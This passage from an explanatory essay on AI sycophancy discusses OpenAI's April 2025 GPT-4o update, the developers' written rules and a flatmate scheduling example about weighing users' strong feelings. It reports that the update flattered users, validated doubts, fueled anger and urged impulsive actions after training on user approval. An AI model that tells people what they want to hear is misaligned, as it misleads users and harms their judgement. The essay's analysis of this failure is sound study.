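| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

A test through the developer interface would have missed about half of the sycophancy that users encounter in three of the four models. In DeepSeek, it would have found nearly twice as much as users encounter.

Making a model immune to insistence would also be a mistake, because insistent users are sometimes right. *AfriSyCo* (2026) describes SycoBench-600, a test that separately measures whether a model resists misleading pressure and whether it accepts genuine corrections. A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on the first measure and fail the second.

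### What happened when OpenAI trained on approval

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model was flattering users but also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

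The update included several changes, among them a new training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can click under an answer. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check, but it didn't establish how much the buttons contributed. Most people have no need to click the buttons, and those who do are probably more pleased or more annoyed than the rest, so the signal is likely to give extra weight to strong reactions, whatever provoked them.

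Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Its release process had no test for sycophancy at the time.

Users' approval would probably mislead other companies too. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people found the accurate chatbot less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the one with no special instructions. A developer who gave extra weight to users' enthusiasm could easily end up with a less accurate chatbot.

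An AI that gives weight to how strongly its users feel may also end up with more strongly opinionated users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more extreme and more certain in their attitudes, and rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. This bears on Tyler Cowen's worry that rewarding intense preferences creates more of them, though the chatbots agreed with people in general, not only those with strong feelings. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* found no detectable difference in how often people changed their opinions. Both findings can be correct, because someone can come to hold the same opinion more strongly.

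### Developers' written rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) sets out how the company's models should behave. Under its section "Don't be sycophantic", a model should keep its factual answers the same however the user phrases the question. It may sympathise with a user's view but should not adopt it just to agree, and it should not tell white lies to make someone feel better. If a user has cheated on his girlfriend and asks whether she will forgive him, the model should be kind without promising that she will.

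The rules also cover moral pressure. If a user says, for example, that thousands of people will die unless the model breaks one of its higher-level rules, the model should not let this change how it interprets the rule. This protects against manipulation, but it could do harm on the rare occasion when the claim is true.

OpenAI has revised the rules several times. Its *Model Release Notes* describe examples, added in October 2025, of how to respond to users who are in distress or show signs of delusion. The model should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing false or harmful beliefs. Another new section discourages emotional reliance on the chatbot, and an August 2026 update clarifies how to handle false or unsupported premises. Under these rules, a user's feelings can change how the model responds but should not change the facts it gives.

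Anthropic publishes a comparable document, *Claude's constitution*, for its Claude models. The company says in *Claude's new constitution* that it uses the document in training and that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour. *Claude's constitution* warns that this behaviour may not always match the ideals it describes.

Written rules are weak evidence of what a model does. *SpecEval* (2025) finds significant gaps between developers' rules and their models' behaviour. When OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, its rules already discouraged sycophancy.

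### Three people and one assistant

An assistant with several users may have to choose whose preference to satisfy. Suppose Iris, Ben and Omar share a flat and an AI assistant that schedules their noisy cleaning robot. Iris and Ben want the robot to run at 10 a.m. because they like to cook in peace in the evening, but Omar wants 6 p.m. The morning slot is worth 1 unit of welfare each to Iris and Ben.

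In the first version of the example, Omar works nights and sleeps until noon. He would lose 6 units with the morning slot, and he protests loudly. In the second, he works ordinary hours and would lose only 1 unit, but he protests just as loudly. In the third, he works nights again but says only that the evening would suit him a little better.

The assistant could ignore intensity and count each person once. It could treat strong feeling as a reason to ask what is at stake, and then go by the answer. It could give more weight to whoever seems to care more, up to three times anyone else's weight. Or it could give strong feelings their full weight. The table shows the time each policy would choose and its effect on total welfare compared with the evening slot.

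| Policy | Night worker, loud | Little at stake, loud | Night worker, quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore intensity | 10 a.m., −4 | 10 a.m., +1 | 10 a.m., −4 |
| Ask about stakes if someone feels strongly | 6 p.m., 0 | 10 a.m., +1 | 10 a.m., −4 |
| Weight feelings, up to three times | 6 p.m., 0 | 6 p.m., 0 | 10 a.m., −4 |
| Weight feelings fully | 6 p.m., 0 | 6 p.m., 0 | 10 a.m., −4 |

The first column contains the case for paying attention to intensity. An assistant that considers only how many people want each option would wake Omar every day to save two people a small inconvenience. The second column shows how paying attention to intensity can go wrong. Omar sounds identical in the first two versions, so any rule that depends only on how he sounds will treat them the same, whatever cap it uses.

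A cap limits how large a majority one person can overrule. With a cap of three, Omar can overrule two mildly interested flatmates but not four. If the cap were below two, he couldn't overrule even Iris and Ben, and the assistant might as well ignore intensity.

The assistant fails in the third column under every policy, because Omar doesn't show how much he would lose. It can easily fix this by asking all three about their stakes whenever they disagree. It then learns about the night shifts and chooses 6 p.m. in the third version too. Answering takes everyone a few seconds, which is too long for choosing a playlist but very little for setting a daily schedule.

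As in the town's vote, any policy that counts intensity gives people a reason to exaggerate. Once all three flatmates protest equally loudly, the two will outweigh the one again. Asking what each person has at stake doesn't prevent lying, but it is harder to falsely claim to work nights than to type in capitals, especially in front of flatmates.

People also differ in how they express themselves. Someone may write bluntly because of their culture or temperament, or because they are writing in a second language. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that 500 million people across every culture used ChatGPT each week, and that no single default could suit them all. An assistant that gives weight to how strongly users feel would favour expressive users over reserved ones in every household it serves. It could avoid this bias by ignoring intensity or by asking everyone the same question, but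 not by asking only the people who sound upset.

Weighting feelings would also be intrusive, because the assistant would have to keep estimating everyone's emotions from their wording or tone of voice. The European Union bans most use of AI to infer workers' emotions from their voices or faces. Asking about stakes needs less monitoring, but it can also expose private information. If Omar sleeps late because of medication, he may not want his flatmates to know. He could tell the assistant in confidence, but Iris and Ben would then have to accept a decision without hearing the reason for it.

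Giving weight to strong feelings also risks rewarding anger. If a flatmate gets his way by shouting, he has a reason to shout again, and his calmer flatmates learn that staying calm doesn't work. This seems likely, but the sycophancy experiments described here involve one user at a time, so they don't show whether people who share an assistant would become angrier if it gave in to anger. A trial could compare households whose assistants follow different policies, looking at how people talk to the assistant and whether they think its decisions are fair.

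Asking everyone what is at stake for them meets more of these objections than any of the four policies in the table. The assistant still has to compare the answers, and comparing lost sleep with a quiet kitchen is unusually easy. In harder cases, it could pass on each person's reasons to the others and let them decide. Iris and Ben may well give way once they know about the night shifts, without the assistant weighting anyone's preferences.

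Disagreements in a work team are often about what will succeed, so it may be a mistake to ask how much each person has at stake. If two engineers want to release a program today and a third is certain that it will fail, the assistant should ask for her evidence, because neither her certainty nor their confidence is proof. A quiet colleague who has a failed test result deserves more attention than a loud one who has no such evidence.

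The rules developers write for single users may produce odd results in a group. In the October 2025 *Model Spec*, a later instruction replaces an earlier one from an equally authoritative source. This makes sense when one person changes her mind. But if an assistant applied this rule to three flatmates with equal authority, the robot would run whenever the last person to speak wanted, and Omar could win by repeating himself just before the schedule took effect.

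An assistant can also look for other options, which voters in a referendum can't do. Suppose running the robot at 1 p.m. would benefit Iris and Ben by 0.8 units each and harm Omar by 0.5 units, because he is awake by then but still having breakfast. Total welfare would be 1.1 units higher than with the evening slot, and Omar would avoid nearly all of the harm he objected to.
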